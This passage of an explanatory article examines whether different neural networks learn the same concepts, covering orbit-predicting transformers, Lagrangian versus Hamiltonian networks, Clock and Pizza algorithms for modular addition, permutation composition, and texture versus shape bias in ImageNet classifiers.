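The first two terms continue the last step in a straight line, and the third bends the path towards the sun. For example, a planet on a circle of radius 1, with G times the sun's mass equal to 1 and Δt = 0.2, as in the training data, moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one step. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Its acceleration is (−1, 0), and adding 0.04 times this gives a prediction of (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network given two positions can extend the straight line from them, so the force is the main thing left to compute.

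With a long context, a network can find the ellipse instead. Every point (x, y) on an ellipse with the sun at one focus satisfies

r = p − e₁x − e₂y,

where r is the distance from the sun, and the three numbers p, e₁ and e₂ fix the ellipse's size, shape and orientation. Three exact positions are enough to solve for them, and further positions help to average out noise. Kepler's rule of equal areas then determines how far along the ellipse the planet will have moved by the next observation. The short method handles noise badly. If each coordinate has an independent error of typical size σ, the straight-line part of the prediction has an error of about 2.2σ, because the formula doubles one position and subtracts another. This probably explains why the networks with longer contexts predicted distant positions more accurately.

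A bias can also come from an extra task during training. Kepler's rule of equal areas is equivalent to a planet's angular momentum staying constant. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) reports that training a planetary transformer to also output angular momentum improved its forecasts of position, even though the forecasts don't use that output.

### How different the two orbit networks are

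The evidence that these networks have learned two theories comes almost entirely from linear probes, which can still partly recover the weaker quantity from each network, so neither network lacks the other's concept altogether. The difference in precision is large, since an R² of 0.9 means the probe's typical error is about a third of the quantity's usual variation, compared with about 3% for an R² of 0.999. We would also need to know how well the same probe does on an untrained network, because Hermann and Lampinen could read an object's colour from one.

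The inputs don't force the networks apart either. Two nearby positions give the planet's distance r and its speed v, and in the units above, half the length of the ellipse is

1 / (2/r − v²).

Without noise, a network given two positions has enough information to find the whole ellipse, and a network given a hundred can compute the force from the latest one alone. Anyone who knows a planet's position and velocity can translate Newton's description of its orbit into Kepler's and back. The translation isn't linear, so the two networks may be incompatible in the sense that no simple map connects them, but they could still predict the same path for every planet.

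Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can detect only what the researcher already knows to look for. A network with a high score for the ellipse might rely on some other quantity that varies with it. They also speculate that a network with Newton's theory would handle situations unlike its training data, while one that fits curves would not, but they didn't test this. On orbits like those in the training data, the Keplerian networks predicted better.

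More orbits of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) illustrates this with two laws that produce exactly the same circular motion. No amount of data from that motion can distinguish them, but starting the object differently can. Suppose one planet is pulled by Newton's force, which weakens with distance, and another by a spring-like force that grows with distance. Both can travel around a circle of radius 1 at speed 1. If both start from the same point on the circle and in the same direction as before, but at speed 1.2, the first gets as far as about 2.57 from the center, while the second never gets farther than 1.2.

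A similar change would test a network with a long context. A planet would circle the sun at speed 1 for 50 observations, then suddenly speed up to 1.2, and the network would receive a few more positions. In Newton's theory, only the current position and velocity matter, so the planet should reach a distance of 2.57 about 37 steps later. A network that fits one ellipse to its entire record would keep the planet much closer to the old circle. Only the sudden change of speed would be new, since the training data include ellipses of the new orbit's size and shape, so a failure would be hard to blame on unfamiliar numbers.

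We wouldn't learn much from this test about a network with a context of two. Once both positions in its context come after the change, it has no access to the old circle, so it could pass whether it computes a force or works out a new ellipse each time. To tell these apart, we would have to change the network's internal activity and see how its predictions change. If the network uses the encoded force to predict the next position, changing that force by a known amount should move the predicted position by 0.04 times the resulting change in acceleration.

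Researchers have already done tests of this kind on other physical systems. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) describes transformers trained on simple equations with an adjustable parameter. The researchers ran each network twice on the same history with different parameter values, then copied one layer's attention output from one run into the other. For one family of equations, replacing the second layer's attention output moved the prediction almost all the way to that of the other run in two seeds, but only about 59% of the way in a third. The parameter evidently affected the prediction through different layers in different seeds, although all the networks learned the same task. According to a summary from IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, correlational and causal tests showed that a transformer trained on oscillating systems encoded a standard mathematical tool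 for calculating an oscillator's future state, and that its output depended on this encoding.

### One equation for several systems

In the orbit experiments, the researchers influenced which theory each network learned by choosing the context length. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, kept the design the same and varied the random seed. Their model, MASS, has a small network for each physical system, which takes an object's position x and velocity y and outputs a single number S. A final layer, shared by all the systems, calculates how S changes as x and y change, and combines these rates of change into 172 candidate terms. It then predicts the object's acceleration as a weighted sum of the terms. A trained model's theory consists of its functions S and the weights in this sum.

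These terms include what the network would need for two standard formulations of mechanics. Let T be the kinetic energy, which comes from motion, and V the potential energy, such as that of a stretched spring. The Lagrangian is usually T − V and the Hamiltonian is usually T + V. With subscripts for derivatives, so that Sₓ is the rate at which S changes with position, the two rules for the acceleration are

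Lagrangian: S_yy⁻¹(Sₓ − S_xy · y)

Hamiltonian: −Sₓ, if velocity can stand in for momentum.

Fu and colleagues began with a harmonic oscillator, a weight on a spring whose acceleration is ẏ = −x in suitable units. A network trained from one random seed learned this motion accurately but used about 42 terms. For a spring, the second derivatives of S can be constants, so multiplying a term by them only rescales it, and many of the 172 terms are equivalent. Most of this network's terms were strongly correlated with one another. Comparing two networks by their active terms would therefore make them look much more different than they are.

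Fu and colleagues then added a pendulum, a gravitational system and a relativistic oscillator, one after another, and trained on all the systems seen so far. Some seeds that had succeeded earlier failed when a new system was added, while others failed on a simple system and recovered after training on harder ones as well. In the seed they examined most closely, the number of important terms fell with each new system, from 20 to 6 for the spring. The order of the systems also mattered. Networks that started with the spring kept using terms that multiply x, while those that started with harder systems relied more on Sₓ and y.

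To sort the networks into theories, Fu and colleagues fitted each learned S with

S ≈ c₁T + c₂V.

They called a network Hamiltonian if c₁ and c₂ had the same sign, and Lagrangian if the signs were opposite. After training on the spring, or on the spring and the pendulum, more than 90% of networks were Hamiltonian. Once the training also included the gravitational system, most were Lagrangian, and this held as more systems were added. They ran these experiments with 1,000 seeds, and the last two systems they added were invented.

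The sign alone doesn't establish that the networks split between two theories and later switched. For the spring, T = y²/2 and V = x²/2. If S = T − V, then Sₓ = −x, and a weight of +1 on Sₓ gives the correct acceleration. If S = T + V, then Sₓ = x, and a weight of −1 gives the same result. The minus sign is in the first network's function, but in the second network it is in the shared equation. The same exchange works for the pendulum and for gravity, so on those systems a Hamiltonian network and a Lagrangian one could differ only in where the minus sign appears.

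The later shift towards Lagrangians is also partly due to the experiment's design. Hamilton's equations use momentum, but the networks received velocities, which are not proportional to momentum in the relativistic systems. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their coordinates prevent the Hamiltonian from fitting well, so the shift is "not extremely surprising". But the design can't fully explain the shift, because it began with the gravitational system, where velocity and momentum are interchangeable and the Hamiltonian rule works perfectly.

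Fu and colleagues also tested whether they could convert the terms in a trained network into the terms of each formulation. R² was higher for the Lagrangian than for the Hamiltonian on all four systems they tested. The gap was large on a double pendulum (0.97 and 0.73) but tiny on the relativistic oscillator (0.9999 and 0.9995). A good conversion doesn't mean the network itself computes the textbook formula. In the closely examined seed, the terms that survived four systems all multiplied x by second derivatives of S, and none of them appears in either of the rules above.

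The short answer in "Do Two AI Scientists Agree?" is yes, based partly on a comparison of 50 seeds trained on the same system. In most seeds, a single pattern accounted for over 90% of the variation in the terms' contributions, and this pattern was strongly correlated across seeds. But for the four standard systems, the pattern corresponds mainly to the true acceleration. Any two networks that predict the acceleration correctly will share it, whatever theory they use, so the correlation is better evidence that the networks agree on the acceleration than that they agree on the theory.

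### Translating between the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian

Even a network that followed the textbook Lagrangian exactly would not contradict one that followed the textbook Hamiltonian. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k. Its Lagrangian is

L = ½mẋ² − ½kx².

The Lagrangian rule, known as the Euler–Lagrange equation, is

d/dt(∂L/∂ẋ) − ∂L/∂x = 0.

Here ∂L/∂ẋ = mẋ and ∂L/∂x = −kx, so the equation becomes mẍ = −kx, which is Newton's law for a spring. To translate, define the momentum as p = ∂L/∂ẋ = mẋ, and let

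H = pẋ − L = p²/2m + ½kx².

This is the Hamiltonian. Hamilton's two equations are

ẋ = ∂H/∂p = p/m and ṗ = −∂H/∂x = −kx.

Since p = mẋ, the second also implies mẍ = −kx. Conversely, we can start from H and recover the velocity as ∂H/∂p and the Lagrangian as pẋ − H. The two descriptions therefore make the same predictions.

They are therefore compatible in the sense that they give the same answers, and a standard map translates each into the other. But the map applies to the whole description, and a value of L alone doesn't determine a value of H. Let m = k = 1. If the weight is at x = 3 with velocity 4, then L = 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 and H = 12.5. If it is at x = 0 with velocity √7, L is still 3.5, but H is now 3.5. An experimenter who recorded only the number S from two networks would find no map between them, linear or otherwise, and might conclude that the networks had irreconcilable concepts.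 If the experimenter also had position and velocity, they could find the translation immediately.

A map between two networks' activations can therefore fail even when their theories are equivalent, if the map leaves out part of what each theory uses. The theories here are equivalent because of the mathematics of mechanics, so this case doesn't show whether models that make the same predictions must have matching concepts in general.

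The two descriptions can conflict if a learner carries over only part of one. For a slow object of mass 1, momentum equals velocity, so a learner that has seen only slow springs might shorten the Hamiltonian rule to "acceleration is −∂H/∂x". A relativistic object of the same mass has momentum ẋ/√(1 − ẋ²), where ẋ is its velocity as a fraction of the speed of light. At 80% of the speed of light, an object on a spring has only 0.216 times the acceleration that the shortened rule predicts. The full Hamiltonian and Lagrangian descriptions both give the right value because they use the correct momentum. The learner's predictions would match theirs for slow springs, but its error on a fast spring would show that it had learned a different theory.

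## Clock and Pizza, two accounts of how networks add on a circle

Two networks can give the same answer to every input while computing it differently. The Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian also predict the same motion, and physicists know how to translate one into the other, but for two networks researchers have to find the translation themselves, if there is one. They have studied such differences between networks most closely in modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 11 is 8, because the count starts again after 12. The sum of a and b modulo n is the remainder after dividing a + b by n.

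In most of these experiments n is 59, so researchers can check a trained network on all 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers. The networks below get essentially every pair right, so their answers almost always agree. The dispute over whether they are incompatible is about whether a simple map connects their inner variables.

These networks first convert each number into a list of learned values, called its embedding. In many of them, certain combinations of those values place the numbers on circles. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour takes up 30°, so the number t sits at the point (cos 30t°, sin 30t°). This puts 3 at 90°, the point (0, 1), and 5 at 150°, the point (−0.87, 0.5).

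### Two ways to add 3 and 5

One method is to add the angles. 90° and 150° make 240°, which is 8 o'clock. The network has coordinates rather than angles, so it has to multiply sines and cosines:

cos 240° = cos 90° · cos 150° − sin 90° · sin 150° = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5

sin 240° = sin 90° · cos 150° + cos 90° · sin 150° = −0.87 + 0 = −0.87

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(240° − 30c°), which is 1 for c = 8 and 0.87 for c = 7 and c = 9. Neel Nanda and colleagues found this method in small transformers in 2023, and it became known as the Clock.

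*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described another method, which begins by averaging the two points. The average of (0, 1) and (−0.87, 0.5) is (−0.43, 0.75). This point is 0.87 from the centre in the direction 120°, which is half of 240°, so doubling the direction gives the answer. For 9 + 11 the average points towards 300°, and doubling that gives 600°, the same direction as 240°. The averages of all pairs that add up to 8 lie on one line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

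The Pizza can double an angle without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for these networks. Their units pass on positive totals and replace negative ones with zero, so two units with opposite signs add up to an absolute value. If the average is (x, y), the network can compute

|x| − |y| = 0.43 − 0.75 = −0.32

(|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 = (0.32 − 1.18) / 1.41 = −0.61.

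The point (−0.32, −0.61) lies at about 243°, close enough to 240° for 8 to get the highest score.

With exact doubling, the scores for an answer c would be

Clock: cos(30°(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(15°(a − b))| · cos(30°(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the length of the average, so the Pizza is less confident when the two numbers are far apart.

| Sum | Clock's score for 8 | Pizza's score for 8 |
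|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza fails completely for numbers directly opposite each other on the clock. 3 is at (0, 1) and 9 is at (0, −1), so their average is (0, 0), which has no direction. The averages for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are also (0, 0), although the three sums have different answers. With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but the average for the most nearly opposite pairs has less than 3% of its full length.

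A Pizza network therefore needs circles of several frequencies, where the numbers wrap around some circles more times than others. On a circle with 60° per hour, 3 and 9 both land at 180°, so their average has full length. The point opposite this average is at 0°, which is 12 on the ordinary clock face, the right answer. The same method works for 2 + 8, since both numbers land at 120° and the opposite point is at 300°, or 10 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues found backup circles of this kind in one of their networks, in addition to its three main circles. Removing such a circle from a similar network early in training lowered its accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, but the backup circles hardly mattered by the end of training.

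### Attention and the choice between them

Standard attention in a transformer can multiply quantities from its two inputs, because the attention each input receives depends on the inputs. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with standard attention and others with constant attention, which can only add the inputs. In their main examples, the network with standard attention learned the Clock and the one with constant attention learned the Pizza.

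They told the two apart partly by the scores for right answers. They took the standard deviation of these scores among input pairs the same distance apart, averaged it over all distances, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. This ratio, which they call distance irrelevance, is low if the distance between the inputs largely determines the score, as in the Pizza. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with standard attention.

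The other measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in each input's embedding. For each input, one direction of change raises the score fastest, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs' directions. In the Pizza, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the directions are the same and the cosine is 1. In the Clock, the directions for 3 + 5 are 90° and 150°, so the cosine is 0.5. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for the network with constant attention and 33.36% for the one with standard attention. An exact Clock would average 0 over all pairs, so even the network with standard attention was not a pure Clock.

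Zhong and colleagues also kept only one circle from the embeddings. The Pizza formula then accounted for over 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. That network's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the inputs, whereas the other network's accuracy didn't depend on distance.

As attention strength increased, networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly sharply, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Some networks may have used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Standard attention didn't guarantee a Clock, since several tries with a very wide network produced one that met the paper's definition of a Pizza. In another network with standard attention, Pizza-like patterns appeared early in training and then faded.

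These results cover only part of what the networks learned. About 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain how most of these networks added.

### A shared method based on approximate cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza both carry out the same, more abstract method. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. On a twelve-hour clock, 3 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which narrows the answer to 2, 5, 8 or 11. It leaves 0 when divided by 4, which narrows the answer to 4, 8 or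 12. Each of these evenly spaced sets is called a coset, and only 8 is in both.

Because 59 is prime, the integers mod 59 have no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues instead use approximate cosets, which are runs of neighbours on one of the network's circles. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 7, 8 and 9 are neighbours. On a circle with 150° per hour, the neighbours of 8 are 3 and 1. If one group of units responds to 7, 8 and 9 and another to 3, 8 and 1, only 8 activates both groups.

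McCracken and colleagues prove that if a first-layer unit's input from each number is a wave of a single frequency, the unit responds only on an approximate coset. This follows from the shape of a wave, which is positive over one unbroken stretch of its circle. The description therefore fits almost any network built from such waves.

Their result about the number of circles is more informative. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer's score beats every other score by more than δm if

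m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough, and only nine are needed when n is a hundred times larger. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in trained networks of both attention types and in simpler networks without attention. The number grew roughly with the logarithm of n, except in networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which use every available frequency (29 when n is 59).

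At this level, the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm, although McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits that implement it could be very different.

### Discs and doughnuts

Several of the same researchers went further in December 2025. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, claim that the two attention designs don't even produce different circuits. They sorted each network's units by frequency and studied every unit of one frequency together, as a single object. If θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two inputs on that frequency's circle, the total input to a typical first-layer unit is

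cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ determine which numbers the unit responds to most strongly. If the two phases are equal in every unit, this becomes

(cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ.

The group of units then depends on only the two quantities in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's average. They fill a disc when plotted for all pairs of inputs. If the phases vary independently, the group depends on the sines and cosines of both angles separately, and the plot is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Under these assumptions, the first layer can't produce the Clock's circle of added angles.

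To see which shape occurs, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They examined one group of units in each network. In both groups, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation, and the plot was a disc. A simpler network, which received the two embeddings side by side rather than added together, gave a torus.

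They then repeated the comparison on hundreds of networks (703 of each design, according to the appendix). For each unit, they recorded the pair of numbers that activated it most, which shows how closely its phases agree. To compare the designs, they used maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical. The distance was about 0.02 to 0.03 between the two attention designs, and 0.17 to 0.21 between either of them and the side-by-side design. Even the smaller difference was statistically significant.

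For deeper networks, they used Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in a shape. A disc has one piece and no loops, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and a hollow. Across 100 seeds at each of three depths, both attention designs mostly began with a disc and either kept it or moved to a circle. The side-by-side networks went from a torus to a circle.

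This is good evidence that the textbook Clock poorly describes the first layer in networks with standard attention. But the claim that the two designs are the same is too strong. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also computed the two older measures, and the distance between the attention designs was 0.77 on gradient symmetricity, although only 0.21 on distance irrelevance. They report that a few units in networks with standard attention respond directly to the sum of the inputs, as the Clock would require. A shared Pizza is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that the standard network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance between the inputs when only a single circle was left.

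They suggest that even the side-by-side network belongs to the same family, because adding pairs of coordinates turns a torus into a disc. That linear map can't be reversed, because 3 + 9 and 2 + 8 are different points on the torus but both land at the centre of the disc. By the two-way test, the first layers of these networks therefore differ by more than a change of coordinates, even though the networks give the same answers.

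### The same dispute about permutations

Researchers have had a similar argument about how networks combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and a network can learn to predict the single rearrangement that has the same effect as two in a row. This task and modular addition are both examples of group composition, where a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo.

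Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve such tasks by multiplying matrices. One can assign a matrix to every rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two rearrangements. If M(a) is the matrix for rearrangement a, the network scores each possible answer c by adding up the diagonal entries of

M(a) · M(b) · M(c)⁻¹.

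The total is largest when c is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix. For clock arithmetic, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2 cos(30°(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the scores predicted from two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the actual scores. They could also recover the product matrices almost perfectly from the network's activity. Across 50 seeds, networks differed in which families they learned and how many. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general method, but its details vary somewhat arbitrarily.

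Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. In their account, units test conditions such as whether card 1 ends up in place 5. It does if the first rearrangement moves card 1 to some place and the second moves the card in that place to place 5. A unit receives one number for each rearrangement (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the place involved), and the two numbers cancel exactly when the places match. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of card and place, identify the resulting rearrangement. For each test, the 24 rearrangements that pass it form a coset.

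Stander and colleagues tested this by altering the networks. If the networks rely on cancellation, flipping the sign of one rearrangement's inputs should ruin the result, and flipping both should do no harm. Accuracy was 0% with one flipped and 100% with both flipped. Their account also predicts that units would work better if they responded to negative totals as well as positive ones. When the researchers replaced each unit's response with an absolute value, without retraining, average loss fell from about 2 in a million to less than one in a trillion. They saw no reason to expect this improvement if the networks were multiplying matrices.

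They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest family, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. But the two accounts are closer than they look, because the answers to the twenty-five questions, written as 1 for yes and 0 for no in a five-by-five grid, form a matrix for the rearrangement. A linear map could therefore recover matrices from a network that only tracked where each card went.

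Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) made a connection of this kind explicit in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They found that the learned matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. In the five-card case these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, so one can describe a unit by the matrices or by where they send each vector.

Wu and colleagues also proposed judging such explanations by whether they help a program guarantee a network's accuracy faster than trying every input. A program based on their own explanation was three times faster than trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the five-card networks and gave a weaker guarantee for the rest. They couldn't obtain a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, so their account is more complete.

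### Choosing a level of description

Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. The two attention designs match if we record only answers or approximate cosets. They nearly match in the shape of their first-layer activity, and they differ in how their scores respond to small changes in each input. With enough detail, any two seeds differ. (Lists of features drawn from a single language model raise a similar problem.)

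Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define equivalence in a way that makes this dependence explicit. An interpretation describes an algorithm at a chosen level of abstraction, and any network that fits the description is an implementation of it. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. They show that defining equivalence without choosing a level leads to absurd results.

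Their test, called congruity, doesn't require anyone to know either algorithm:

1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task.
2. Measure how well a linear map can translate between the representations of a network and one of its own variants, and between that variant and the other network.
3. Repeat this many times for both networks. If each is always closer to its own variants, congruity is 0. If it is closer only half the time, congruity is 1.

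The experiment used transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It compared six handwritten algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. A researcher interested in the exact steps would treat all six algorithms as different, while one interested in the general strategy would group them into sorting and counting.

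Sun and Toneva also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found different circuits for this task in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

The definition doesn't specify a level of detail, but it suggests that a good one would ignore changes that don't affect the behaviour we want to explain and keep those that do. Approximate cosets are detailed enough to predict the sums that intact networks produce. They are too coarse to predict what happens when all but one circle is removed, because one of Zhong and colleagues' networks then fails at particular distances and the other does not.

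Congruity can't yet replace this kind of judgement. Someone has to know which parts of a network matter for the task in order to make the variants. The comparison also relies on linear maps, which could miss a non-linear translation, such as the one between a planet's elliptical orbit and its position and velocity. Sun and Toneva's three applications don't include modular addition. A direct test on that task would be to remove circles, or the few units that respond to the sum, from many networks of both attention designs. If the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm at that level of detail, the damaged networks should make errors on the same pairs of numbers.

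## What different image classifiers treat as the same object

Researchers could check the modular addition networks on every possible input, but they can't do this with image classifiers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so any test set contains only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures. Two networks that recognize nearly all the cats in a test set could still disagree about many other pictures.

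Most research on this question uses ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories. The networks studied are mostly convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN slides small filters across the picture, and each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge, wherever it appears. Later layers apply more filters to the results.

### Matching the units of two networks

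Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four CNNs on ImageNet from different random seeds, reaching accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. To compare two networks, the researchers ran both on the same photographs, correlated each unit in one with every unit in the same layer of the other, and then looked for each unit's closest counterpart.

| Layer | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
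|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

A unit can lack a counterpart even if the networks share a concept. For example, one network might use six units to represent faces and the other five. Li and colleagues therefore also fitted linear maps that predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network. In the first two layers, a few units were usually enough. In the later layers, the maps predicted poorly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the representations differed or the fitting had failed.

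Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, compared networks without matching their units. They trained ten copies of a CNN from different seeds on small photographs in ten categories, then showed each copy the same 1,000 test pictures. In each layer of each network, they measured how different the responses to every pair of pictures were, which gave 499,500 distances. The squared correlation between two networks' distances measures how much they agree on which pictures are alike.

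Agreement fell with depth, to 44% in one architecture and 71% in another. In AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, agreement fell no lower than 62%. Changing only the random seed reduced agreement about as much as training on entirely different photographs from the same categories.

The networks disagreed mostly within categories. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged each network's responses to the 100 pictures in a category, the distances between the ten averages agreed at 88% across networks, compared with 44% for distances between individual pictures in the same layer. The distance between cats and trucks was similar across networks, but they differed in which cats they represented as similar to each other, which their training task didn't require them to agree on.

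Even 44% doesn't show that the representations can't be translated into each other, because changing only the coordinates, such as by rescaling one unit, can alter most of the distances.

Differences between architectures are larger. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reports that networks from the same family are much more alike than networks from different families. Although all the networks learned from the same dataset, they were not significantly more alike than two monkeys were. The choice of measure matters here too, since earlier studies that compared errors found networks much more consistent with one another than people are.

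### A cat with an elephant's skin

These comparisons use ordinary photographs, in which a cat's outline and a cat's fur nearly always appear together. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) separated the two using style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The 1,280 resulting pictures included a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. For that picture, "cat" counted as a shape decision and "elephant" as a texture decision.

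| | Shape decisions, as a share of shape and texture decisions |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks had correctly classified the original objects and textures, so the conflict between cues is what divided them from people.

The percentages leave out every answer that matched neither cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report that their own ResNet-50's answers matched the texture for 48.4% of the pictures and the shape for 11.7%, which leaves about 40% that matched neither. A network like this leans towards texture, but it doesn't apply a texture rule as consistently as the most stable grammar networks applied move-first.

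To test whether the architecture was responsible, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images made 81% of its decisions by shape. It also put the right category among its top five guesses for 82.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, despite having trained only on the repainted ones.

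Texture also helps a lot in classifying ordinary photographs. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category in its top five for 70% of them, but for only 10% of the repainted ones. ImageNet is therefore something like an ambiguous training set, in which local patterns and overall shape each predict most of the labels.

Hermann and colleagues looked for the source of the preference. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention changed the share of shape decisions only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%. In three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system, the share was between 15% and 37%. The method of cropping the training pictures had a larger effect. Standard training uses random crops, some covering as little as 8% of the photograph, and these often cut off the object's outline. Using centre crops instead raised the share of shape decisions from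 19.5% to 28.4%.

Combining larger random crops, distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training raised the figure to 62.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. This network still chose the texture for 23.3% of the conflicting pictures and matched neither cue for 38.4%, so it had not learned to classify consistently by shape.

These results limit what the test can show about inductive bias. The four networks in the table were trained on the same kind of data, and their results range from 17.2% to 42.9%, which suggests that architecture or training method matters. Changing the training pictures had a far larger effect, raising the figure from 22% to 81%. But the repainted photographs provide evidence that texture is unreliable, which the ordinary network's training data lacked, so this change doesn't show that networks can draw different concepts from the same evidence.

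### Damaging one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They argue that the test gave texture an advantage because the borrowed textures also carried colour and pieces of outline, and filled the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

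They also argue that a network's answer when cues conflict shows which cue it weights more heavily, but not which one it needs. For example, a network might recognize a cat from either its outline or its fur, but give the fur slightly more weight. It would classify by texture whenever the two conflicted, yet still recognize a cat with no visible fur.

Burgert and colleagues therefore damaged one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed the pictures to weaken texture and converted them to grey to remove colour. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid disrupts the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts, which they call local shape. The table shows the accuracy of twenty people and some of the twelve networks as a percentage of their accuracy on the intact pictures.

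| | Overall shape damaged | Local shape damaged | Texture damaged | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

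A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into patches and relates them through attention. Here the ViT did about as well as a ResNet-50 with modern training, although earlier researchers had credited the ViT's design with a weaker texture bias. CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions, came closest to people. Training can't be the whole explanation, because EfficientNet and several other CNNs depended heavily on local shape despite modern training. Burgert and colleagues suggest that these CNNs' architecture or limited capacity may be responsible.

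The basic ResNet-50's low score on shuffled pictures is hard to reconcile with a rule based only on texture, because shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact. But the tests damaged the two cues very unequally. When Burgert and colleagues checked their methods on 800 photographs, smoothing left about 52% of the texture by their measure, while the finer shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. The basic ResNet-50 therefore kept 79.5% of its accuracy on pictures that still had much of their texture. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces, and some modern training methods damage pictures in similar ways, so they may have prepared the networks trained with them for this test.

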